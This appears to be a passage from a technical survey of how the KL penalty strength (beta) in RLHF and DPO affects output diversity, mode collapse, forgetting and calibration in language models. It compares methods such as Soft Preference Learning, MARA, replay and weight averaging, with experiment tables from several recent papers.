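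Three scores measured the diversity of responses. One counts distinct word sequences, one compares the meanings of the responses, and one measures how often responses contradict or imply each other.

Coverage of viewpoints is how well a model's answers reflect the range of people's opinions. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. A model that picks a higher minimum wage 99% of the time covers these views badly, even if its wording varies a lot.

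Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. It rises with variety, because different approaches fail on different problems, but it also rises with accuracy. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, therefore measure the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. If q is each solution's share of the correct answers, this pairwise diversity is 1 − Σq². Two invented models show how the measures can disagree:

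| Model | Correct per attempt | Pass@8 | Different solutions expected in 8 attempts | Pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the same solution | 90% | Over 99.9% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Uses two solutions equally often | 30% | 94% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, of problems with many correct solutions. A program checks whether an answer is right and which solution it uses. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in July 2026, answered correctly in all 1,024 attempts at 128 graph-colouring problems. Yet eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions each, 512 attempts found between one and four. OpenAI's training settings are not public, so these figures don't reveal how much beta contributed.

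### How the objective concentrates outputs

Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to the penalised objective itself. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and a share p of labellers prefers the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the optimal model's odds of giving the first response are

( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

A beta of 0.1 raises the labellers' odds to the tenth power, so an 80/20 split (4 to 1) becomes about a million to one in the optimal model. The table shows how often that model gives the majority's choice.

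| Labellers who prefer it | Beta 1 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Effectively 100% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a beta between 0.01 and 0.1. In the survey example, if the rewards reflect the votes and the reference model gives each answer equal probability, a model trained with a beta of 0.1 chooses the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

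The same effect can lower pass@k. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, where 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that uses both methods equally often, the trained model tries coordinates only 1.7% of the time. It has a 24% chance of trying them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with over 99.9% if it used them 40% of the time, as in the training data.

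Whether this concentration is a fault depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues report that labellers disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and that much of the disagreement is probably random error. Amplifying the majority's preference removes mistakes if one response is better and the minority misjudged it, but it removes a legitimate view if the minority holds a different one. The reward model learns the same gap in both cases, so beta has the same effect on both.

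### When correct answers earn equal rewards

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to reinforcement learning in general. If two responses are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, a beta of 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

Automatic checks usually give every correct answer the same reward. The reward terms then cancel in the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers, so that ratio stays the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of beta. For example, suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A 9% of the time and by method B 1% of the time. With a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any wrong one, the optimal shares are 21% and 2.3% at a beta of 1, and 90% and 10% at a beta of 0.1. Lowering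 beta makes wrong answers rarer but leaves method A nine times as common as method B.

If the rarer response has the higher reward, there is one beta at which the two are equally likely:

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log-probability under the reference)

In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the more common of two good responses a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. Their log-probabilities under the reference were −4.05 and −5.95, so the two should be equally likely after training at a beta of 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained model preferred the more common response at a beta of 0.15 and the rarer one at 0.10. Lowering beta makes the two responses more evenly balanced until beta reaches about 0.13, and less balanced after that. In theory, then, a higher beta does not always mean more diversity.

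Training can narrow outputs further than the optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several betas and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single answer. Most converged on 1, which the original model favoured, but the rest converged on 2. The optimum can't explain the runs that converged on 2, because with equal rewards 1 should have stayed more common.

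d'Aliberti and colleagues suggest that the cause is a feedback loop. A solution that the model happens to produce more often gets more reinforcement, so the model produces it more often still. A rare solution eventually stops appearing in the samples, and training can then no longer reinforce it. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning reduced pairwise diversity in 14 of 15 combinations of task and training method. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After one of the methods, this fell to as few as 22.

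### Why forward KL is not enough

The usual penalty only weakly protects against narrowing, so an obvious remedy is to reverse it and use KL(reference ‖ trained), which machine-learning texts call the forward KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal probability of a response y then becomes

β × Q(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Q is the reference, r is the reward, and Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. When two responses have equal rewards, the denominators are equal, so the responses again keep their old ratio at every beta. Reversing the penalty therefore does nothing to make a rare correct method more common relative to a common one.

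A larger beta helps preserve diversity when responses have different rewards. The table shows how often the trained model still gives the worse of two responses when their rewards differ by 1 and the reference model gives each half the time.

| Beta | Usual penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | Effectively 0% | 0.5% |

The forward KL penalty makes the concentration much weaker, but a low beta still leaves nearly all the probability on the best response. Forward KL is known for preserving every option because of how it behaves in a different problem, where a model with limited flexibility is fitted to a fixed target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for rewards in general, maximising reward with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to fitting any such target.

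A developer can instead keep the same target and change how training approaches it. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026), the target is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones left in the same relative proportions. The researchers argue that this target is sound because it includes every correct solution the reference model can produce. They attribute the loss of diversity to the usual training method, which minimises the reverse KL to the target and can therefore produce a model that misses some of those solutions.

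A toy experiment in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this explanation for models that cannot represent the target exactly. The models chose each token based only on the one before it. Training them with the usual penalty at a beta of 0.02 made 99.6% of outputs valid but left very little variety, and the forward KL from the target to the trained model averaged 5.86. The lowest forward KL that a model of this kind could achieve was 0.95, but only 43% of that model's outputs were valid. A limited model may therefore have to trade validity against variety. The trade-off may be much milder for large language models, which are far more flexible.

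Kruszewski and colleagues tested a family of divergences between the forward and reverse KL, set by a number α. Values near 0 favour covering the whole target, while values near 1 favour avoiding wrong answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, then had it attempt each of 200 new problems 256 times. They called a problem easy if at least 80% of the attempts succeeded.

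| Training | Easy problems | Problems never solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56–64 | 27–28 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 137 | 49 |
| GRPO, beta 0.1 | 90 | 27 |
| New method, α = 0.999 | 132 | 37 |
| New method, α = 0.25 | 90 | 23 |

(The original model's counts differ slightly between the two sets of comparisons.)

Without a penalty, GRPO made many more problems easy, but the trained model failed all 256 attempts at 24 problems that the original model had sometimes solved. A beta of 0.1 reduced that number to 3 but made fewer problems easy. The new method with an α of 0.25 did about as well as the penalised version on easy problems and solved a few more of the hardest ones. In this experiment, an ordinary KL penalty provided most of the protection against losing the ability to solve problems.

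In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this choice a neglected way to stop pass@k from falling while single-attempt accuracy rises. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) presents a method that approximates the forward KL to a reward-based target within each group of samples, because sampling from the whole target is impractical. Such methods can help a model keep the solutions in its target, but if the target gives a solution almost no probability, the model will learn to do the same.

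### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

The usual KL penalty does two jobs, as Slocum and colleagues point out. It can be written as

KL(P ‖ Q) = cross-entropy of P relative to Q − entropy of P

The cross-entropy is low when the trained model P produces text that the reference Q considers likely. The entropy is high when P spreads its probability over many outputs. A single beta sets the weight on both, so a developer who wants more variety must also keep the model closer to the reference.

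Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy its own weight, α, which has no connection with Kruszewski and colleagues' α. Beta then applies only to the cross-entropy, and the optimum is proportional to

Q(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y)/α )

Setting α equal to beta gives the usual tilted reference. Setting α to 1 reproduces the labellers' split if the reference is even, so an 80/20 preference stays at 80/20. There is also a version for preference pairs, which replaces the term inside the DPO loss with

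α × ln( P(w)/P(l) ) − β × ln( Q(w)/Q(l) )

where w is the preferred response and l is the rejected one.

SPL works like a sampling temperature, but it flattens the distribution over complete responses, so in theory a response that was more likely than another stays more likely. Raising the ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities one token at a time, so a single unlucky token can turn a story into nonsense.

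A high α has its own drawback, because it also flattens the reference. If beta is 0.1 and α is 1, a response that the reference considers 1,000 times less likely than another becomes only half as likely, assuming equal rewards. There are so many strange responses that together they can take up much of the probability. Slocum and colleagues found that the best settings lay between α = β and α = 1.

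One experiment compared SPL with DPO at different sampling temperatures, using Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on HH-RLHF with a beta of 0.1. SPL offered a better trade-off between diversity and quality than ordinary temperature sampling in all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures. In six of the nine pairings, SPL also did better than all three of the other sampling methods tested, which screen out unlikely tokens.

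The team also gave a 7-billion-parameter model 128 attempts at each of 200 school mathematics problems. On hard problems, which another model had needed more than 64 attempts to solve, SPL beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. SPL matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO was best, since alternative answers help little when the model already has a good chance of being right.

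These experiments show that SPL improves on adjusting the temperature after training. But they all used a beta of 0.1, so they don't show how much of the improvement ordinary DPO would have achieved with a higher beta. The two approaches differ in theory because raising beta also strengthens the pull towards the reference, while raising α weakens it.

### Adjusting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one that the reference considers most likely, z, as the anchor. Every good response y then gets the reward

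r(z) + β × ( ln Q(z) − ln Q(y) )

The second term gives a larger bonus to responses that are rarer under the reference. If method A has a reference probability of 9% and method B has 1%, B receives 0.22 points more than A at a beta of 0.1. In the tilted reference, this bonus exactly cancels B's lower starting probability, so every good response becomes equally likely. Responses below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards.

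In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many models trained with MARA learned to give both answers about equally often. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative requests with a learned reward, and tested it with a different reward model. In the table, RLOO is the reinforcement-learning method that MARA modifies, and the last column counts responses that differ in a way a user would notice.

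| Training | Reward on the test | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the reward and the number of distinct responses, especially with the forward KL penalty. With the usual penalty, the gain in distinct responses over RLOO was only about the size of the statistical error. Responses varied less in meaning under every method, including MARA, even though they varied more in wording. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that reinforcement learning makes this model more diverse.

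MARA also found more high-scoring molecules in two simulated drug-discovery tasks. In one, the number passing the stricter threshold rose from 1,098 to 1,235. Broader measures of chemical variety changed little, which suggests that many of the extra molecules resembled those already found.

MARA depends heavily on the threshold, above which it removes the reference's influence on which responses are likely. This is safe if a program has checked the answers, but a learned reward model may overrate some very unusual text, and MARA would then give that text the largest bonus. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual responses rather than ideas, so a solution that can be worded in many ways can still appear much more often than one that can be worded in few.

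### Sweeps of beta

The sweep by Kirk and colleagues is the main evidence against the simple theory. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts using PPO, with the SFT model as the reference. At their usual beta of 0.05, RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity compared with SFT, in both wording and meaning, though the diversity score based on contradictions hardly changed. Diversity across inputs fell much less.

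They then compared betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, expecting that a higher beta might trade some quality for diversity. Higher betas generally produced worse summaries and lowered per-input diversity. The paper concludes that adjusting the penalty is not a way to trade quality for diversity.

The penalised optimum probably cannot explain this, so something in the training process is a more likely cause. Kirk and colleagues don't offer an explanation. As beta rises, the optimum approaches the SFT model, which was more diverse than the model trained at a beta of 0.05. Diversity could fall before it rises, but a beta of 1 is already 20 times the usual setting.

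One possible cause is how their PPO code scales its updates. At the optimum, reward minus penalty is the same for every response, so there is nothing left to learn. But the code rescales the differences between responses to a standard size, which can amplify small random differences into full-sized updates. A higher beta puts the optimum closer to the starting point, so more of the 750 training steps could reinforce noise. Random reinforcement can reduce variety, much as small populations lose genetic variants by chance. An error in estimating the penalty could also reduce variety, as Shah and colleagues saw when one common estimator made models stop producing their rarer responses.

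The result may also be partly due to chance. The error bars for per-input diversity show how much the scores vary between prompts, not how much they would vary between training runs at the same beta.

In other preference-training experiments, however, a stronger KL penalty preserved diversity. These experiments were published with SuperHF, a 2023 method that trains a model on its own highest-scoring outputs, and CD-RLHF, a 2025 method that adds a reward for novelty. The increase in solved Lean problems at a beta of 0.1 is consistent with this result, although that experiment used verifiable rewards.

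d'Aliberti and colleagues ran the most detailed recent sweep, in October 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on ModeBench using a variant of GRPO, with betas of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the original model as the reference. They compared the penalty with their own remedy, replay. This stores one correct example of each solution that the model finds and regularly trains on all the stored solutions for a problem with equal weight, so a solution found once gets as much practice as one found a hundred times.

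The table shows two of the tasks. In the planning task, the model has to satisfy a list of constraints, and different valid plans count as different solutions. In the mathematics task, different sequences of algebraic steps count as different solutions.

| Task and method | Pairwise diversity | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, beta 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Planning, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| Mathematics, beta 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
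| Mathematics, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On planning, the strong penalty was better on both measures. The original model's pairwise diversity was already about 0.91, and the penalty preserved it, while training without a penalty or replay reduced it to zero. On mathematics, the same penalty kept slightly more diversity than replay did but prevented most of the improvement in accuracy.

The tilted reference suggests why. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a beta of 0.3, training can multiply the odds of being correct by at most e^(1/0.3), or about 28. A model that starts with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem can reach only 2.7% per attempt, or about 20% in eight attempts. A model that starts at 20% can reach 88% per attempt. A strong penalty therefore does little harm on tasks where the reference is already varied and fairly accurate, but it severely limits performance where the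 reference is rarely correct.

On graph colouring, too, replay offered a better trade-off than any of the betas tested. But replay can preserve only solutions that the model finds at least once, and it needs a reliable way to tell solutions apart. A program can do this for colourings or plans, but for essays and advice, a human or a model would have to judge which responses are really different.

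### Diversity among good outputs

Some of the measured loss of diversity may not harm users. Lake and colleagues argued in 2025 that preference training makes responses more alike partly because it removes irrelevant and unhelpful ones. It also encourages longer answers that combine information the original model would spread over several responses. If one answer to the inequality question explains all four policies, a second answer can look very similar without leaving any of them out.

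Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the quality part of this objection in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They compared Llama models at different stages of training on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 creative writing prompts. A program had to run without errors to count as valid, and two valid programs counted as different only if they produced different outputs on the same tests. A language model judged the stories.

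Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models often looked less diverse when quality was ignored, but scored higher than the pretrained and SFT models when only good outputs were counted. Suppose a pretrained model and a preference-trained model each write 100 programs. The pretrained model produces 20 that work, all different, while the preference-trained model produces 90 that work, of which 45 are different. The preference-trained model's working programs are more repetitive, but it provides more than twice as many useful alternatives. In the study's code results, valid programs from preference-trained models varied less among themselves, but these models produced enough additional valid programs to outweigh this.

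The pairwise formula for code counts a valid and an invalid program as different, so a model that writes the same working program half the time and fails otherwise scores about 0.5. This raises the scores of unreliable models, which makes it less likely that the formula produced the advantage of preference training.

The objection is convincing for someone who samples a few stories or programs and wants several good ones. It is less convincing for the ModeBench results, because pairwise diversity there counts only correct answers, and it still fell during training. The objection also does not help someone who needs the rarest solution, as in the Lean experiment, where problems that the original model could solve became unsolvable. The argument about fuller answers does not apply when a response can contain only one choice, such as a game move or a survey option.

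Long answers also make diversity harder to measure. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between models trained to follow general instructions. They suspected that their measures, which suit short texts, worked poorly on longer answers. Their clearest evidence of lost diversity comes from short summaries, which have little room to combine several views.

Shypula and colleagues compared finished models without varying beta, but the tilted reference shows how quality and variety can interact. Suppose a reference model gives a bad response 80% of the time and each of two good responses 10% of the time. The bad response has a reward of 0, and the good ones have rewards of 1 and 0.9.

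| Beta | Responses that are good | Chance that two good responses differ | Chance that two responses are both good and different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 39% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 47% | 44% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Lowering beta from 10 to 0.2 makes good responses far more common and hardly affects the variety among them, so useful diversity rises. Below 0.2, nearly every response is already good, and weakening the penalty further mainly removes the second-best option, so useful diversity falls. A comparison of two betas could find that a stronger penalty helps or harms useful diversity, depending on whether both values are below or above 0.2.

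## Beta and the capabilities a model keeps

Preference training can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the preferences. A higher beta, meaning a stronger KL penalty, usually limits these losses, but it also limits what the model can learn. Other methods often preserve old abilities while giving up less reward.

### Forgotten, suppressed and never gained

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses through alignment training. Researchers measure it by running the same benchmarks before and after training, so the result depends on which model they count as "before". *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin et al., 2024) compares a model after SFT with the same model after RLHF, so its figures leave out anything the model lost during SFT.

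A lower score can mean that the model has lost an ability or that training has suppressed it. In the second case, the model could still solve the problem, but it refuses or answers in a form that the grading program doesn't recognise. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which a little retraining revived apparently lost abilities, and others in which a well-chosen prompt recovered them. These results suggest suppression, because forgotten knowledge should have been harder to recover.

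Their results include a probable case of suppression. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, then fell from 41.6% to zero, probably because it had learned to treat every request like a puzzle. With reinforcement learning on the same puzzle, the win rate was 42.0%.

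A strong KL penalty can also prevent a model from gaining an ability. Comparing the model's scores before and after training can't reveal this, because no score falls. Researchers can detect it only by comparing runs with different penalties.

### How the tax grows with reward

Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round of their main method, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the response that a reward model scored highest for each prompt. This method has no KL penalty. They tested the trained model on reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and common-sense questions.

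As the reward rose over ten rounds, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense accuracy rose and then fell, which is the pattern that defines over-alignment, but it changed by only about one percentage point.

The team also trained the model with PPO at several betas. A higher beta preserved more reading comprehension but reduced the reward. Between 0.3 and 0.05, lowering beta raised the final reward, as expected from the penalised objective. Below 0.05, training collapsed before the reward peaked, and the models were worse than those trained at 0.05. The team saw this pattern across more than 20 runs.

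One sign of collapse was that the model suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. A very low beta can therefore increase refusals even if the reward doesn't favour refusing. On a benchmark, the same failure would count as lost capability.

Ouyang and colleagues had already found that the penalty gave InstructGPT's capabilities limited protection. They therefore mixed the reinforcement-learning updates with updates that made ordinary pretraining text more likely. This removed much of the loss on public benchmarks and worked better than raising beta. Raising beta to even 100 times its usual value did not fully restore reading comprehension, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, while pretraining text exercises a much wider range of skills.

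Replaying pretraining data during RLHF also has limits. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. This protected reading comprehension well, but averaging the model's weights, which requires no pretraining data, better protected translation and common sense. The replayed text was well under 1% of the pretraining data, so it may have contained few examples of some skills.

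Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss of capability in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, they report that fine-tuning these models on safety examples made them safer but worse at reasoning. They used SFT rather than preference training, so beta cannot explain that loss.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging combines a model's weights from before and after training:

averaged weights = (1 − a) × weights before + a × weights after

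Setting a to 0 gives the earlier model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. A developer can try many values without further training.

Lin and colleagues compared model averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and training the model to match its earlier predictions. All of these methods reduced the alignment tax but lost some reward. At a given reward, averaging preserved more capability than nearly every alternative. It also clearly beat PPO with betas from 0.05 to 0.2, although that comparison covers only reading comprehension.

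This advantage over the KL penalty is surprising. DeRa imitates a higher beta by mixing the output scores of the reference and trained models, and averaging the two models' weights has roughly the same effect when training has changed the weights only slightly. If the two effects matched exactly and training reached its optimum, averaging would offer the same trade-off as retraining at a higher beta.

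Lin and colleagues think averaging does better because the two models rely on partly different features of the text, which are unlikely to fail together. They expected the largest benefit from averaging the early layers, whose features are useful for many tasks. Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. PPO's instability may also help explain averaging's advantage, since a penalised run may fall short of the best trade-off its beta allows.

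The team then developed a version that averages different parts of the model in different proportions. Undoing some of Zephyr-7B's training this way raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.10% to 9.32%. The model's older skills also improved, with its reading-comprehension score rising from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation and common-sense scores rising slightly.

### The cost in calibration

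A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argue that lost calibration is part of the alignment tax. They compared the calibration of pretrained models with that of the released chat versions, using expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

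On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy changed slightly, but calibration became far worse in all seven models. Gemma 3 12B scored 42.4% in its pretrained version and 39.8% in its chat version, while its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy.

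Preference training could make a model overconfident by tilting the reference model's probabilities towards answers with higher reward. Suppose the reference model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, which match how often each is right. If the reward is 0.3 points higher for the likelier answer, a beta of 0.1 raises that answer's probability to 97%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. A beta of 1 would raise the probability to only 67%.

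Averaging a pretrained model with its chat model restored much of the calibration that the chat model had lost. For Llama 3.1 8B, a mix closer to the chat model scored 33.0% on GPQA, above both the pretrained model (31.5%) and the chat model (29.1%). The mix had a calibration error of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the chat model. For the two largest Gemma models, the best mix beat the chat model by more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro.

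Averaging also weakens safety training. Toxicity increased as the mix moved towards the pretrained model, though no mix was less safe than the pretrained model. Hu and colleagues compared models before and after all of post-training, including SFT, so their results do not show how much of the overconfidence came from a low beta.

### Choosing the preference data

The size of the tax also depends on the preference pairs. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, developed a method called BALIGN, which selects pairs that should teach the preference without disturbing other abilities. It scores each pair for three risks:

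- **A strong prior preference.** The reference model finds one response much more likely per token than the other. If it already favours the preferred response, the pair teaches little. If it strongly favours the rejected one, learning the preference requires a large change.
- **A difference in length.** When one response is much longer, its length can dominate the log-ratio gap.
- **Similar vocabulary to general tasks.** Training on such a pair may interfere with what the model already knows about those tasks.

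To test the first measure, they sorted the pairs by risk and trained a separate Llama 3.1 8B model on each fifth of the data. Training on the lowest-risk fifth lowered general benchmark scores by 0.08 points, and training on the highest-risk fifth lowered them by 3.48. Models also learned the preference less well from the high-risk pairs. Vocabulary predicted how well a model learned the preference, but not how much it forgot.

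They then ran DPO with a beta of 0.1 on all the helpfulness pairs, on a random 5% of them and on the 5% that BALIGN selected. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, coding and mathematics. They measured preference learning as the increase in how often the model assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

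| Model and training data | General ability lost (points) | Preference learning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | 5.35 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BALIGN's 5% | 0.86 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all pairs | 2.31 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random 5% | 1.13 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BALIGN's 5% | 0.38 | 3.39 |

Much of the protection came from training less. Training on all the pairs took about twenty times as many updates as training on 5% of them, and a random 5% avoided more than half of the loss. On the harmlessness data, random selection protected Llama almost as well as BALIGN did, with a loss of 1.08 points compared with 0.93. BALIGN had a clearer advantage there in preference learning, which improved by 10.82 points, compared with 7.00 for random selection.

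Kim and colleagues also varied beta from 0.01 to 0.5. Raising beta usually preserved more of the model's general ability but made it learn the preference less well, which directly supports the standard view of beta. BALIGN offered a better trade-off than the other selection methods throughout the range. However, ranking accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of a model's own answers.

### Does KL distance predict forgetting?

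If forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its reference, a KL penalty should reduce it. The best-known evidence for this link comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They trained dozens of models from Qwen 2.5 3B on each of three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Some were trained with SFT and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and forgetting was measured on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten much less, even though their training had no KL penalty.

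To find out why, the researchers used a problem small enough for hundreds of training runs. They trained a simple network to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, then continued training it on the digits alone and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the digit task in many ways.

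In the small network, one curve related forgetting to KL divergence for both SFT and reinforcement learning, with an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), quotes the 0.96 in its account of these experiments without mentioning that it comes from the small network.

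Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would move the network least and used those for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. They argue that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own responses. Making the successful ones more common keeps the model near its starting point, while SFT can pull it towards text it would rarely have written. They prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the model closest to the starting one among those that always succeed.

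Reinforcement learning also changed the language models' internal representations less than SFT did. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, their similarity score with the original model's representations was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means no change. This suggests that SFT altered the model more deeply than a change in answer format would.

The results support the idea behind the penalty but do not test the effect of beta. None of the language-model runs had a KL penalty, and the small network had only one penalised version, with a beta of 0.1. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence with the reference model first, while the usual penalty puts the trained model first. The order hardly mattered in the small network, where the usual direction had an R² of 0.93. It may matter more in larger models, since the two divergences responded very differently to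 beta in the ARMOR experiments.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, and tested them on the other tasks, mathematics and safety. Across methods, models and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. Some of their results for the smaller models show how loose the relationship can be:

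| Model and training | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, SFT on general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GRPO on Countdown | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT on general knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |

(Both SFT models learned from correct answers that the original model had written.)

Response length may explain part of the mismatch, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. For each combination of model and task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss. KL divergence therefore seems more useful for comparing methods on one task than for predicting how many points a model will lose.

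Chen and colleagues also tested the penalty directly by running GRPO with betas of 0.05 and 0. The two versions learned and forgot similar amounts, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Training on the model's current responses mattered more than the penalty. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

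A KL penalty with a beta of 0.05 may have little effect in experiments that give a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It still lets training multiply the odds of success by up to 485 million, so it mainly discourages drift that earns no reward. Reinforcement learning on a model's own responses seems to produce little of that drift.

DPO probably causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, because it trains on a fixed set of responses that other models or people may have written. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a similar preference method without a reference model, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Beta may therefore protect capabilities more in DPO than in reinforcement learning. The large recovery in Zephyr's mathematics score when its beta doubled is consistent with this.

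### A sweep of thirteen betas

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026), the most detailed DPO sweep, reached a more complicated conclusion. Pollanen trained the pretrained the Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B models at 13 betas from 0.0005 to 0.1, running each for 200 steps with four preference pairs per step. The tests covered logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims, with two to four questions on each. A positive score means the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, after adjusting for length.

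Mistral's logic score was positive only at betas of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Llama's was negative at every beta, while Qwen's scores changed smoothly. The table shows part of the Mistral results, and its last column shows the reported preference margin divided by beta.

| Beta | Logic | Formatting | Negation | Reported margin | Margin ÷ beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 4.44 | 4.25 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
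| 0.002 | −0.64 | −0.13 | 5.12 | 3.8 | 1,900 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | −1.11 | 3.61 | 7.3 | 913 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 | 3.83 | 5.0 | 556 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | −1.09 | 3.67 | 4.5 | 375 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | −1.17 | 3.17 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 | 2.02 | 8.3 | 83 |

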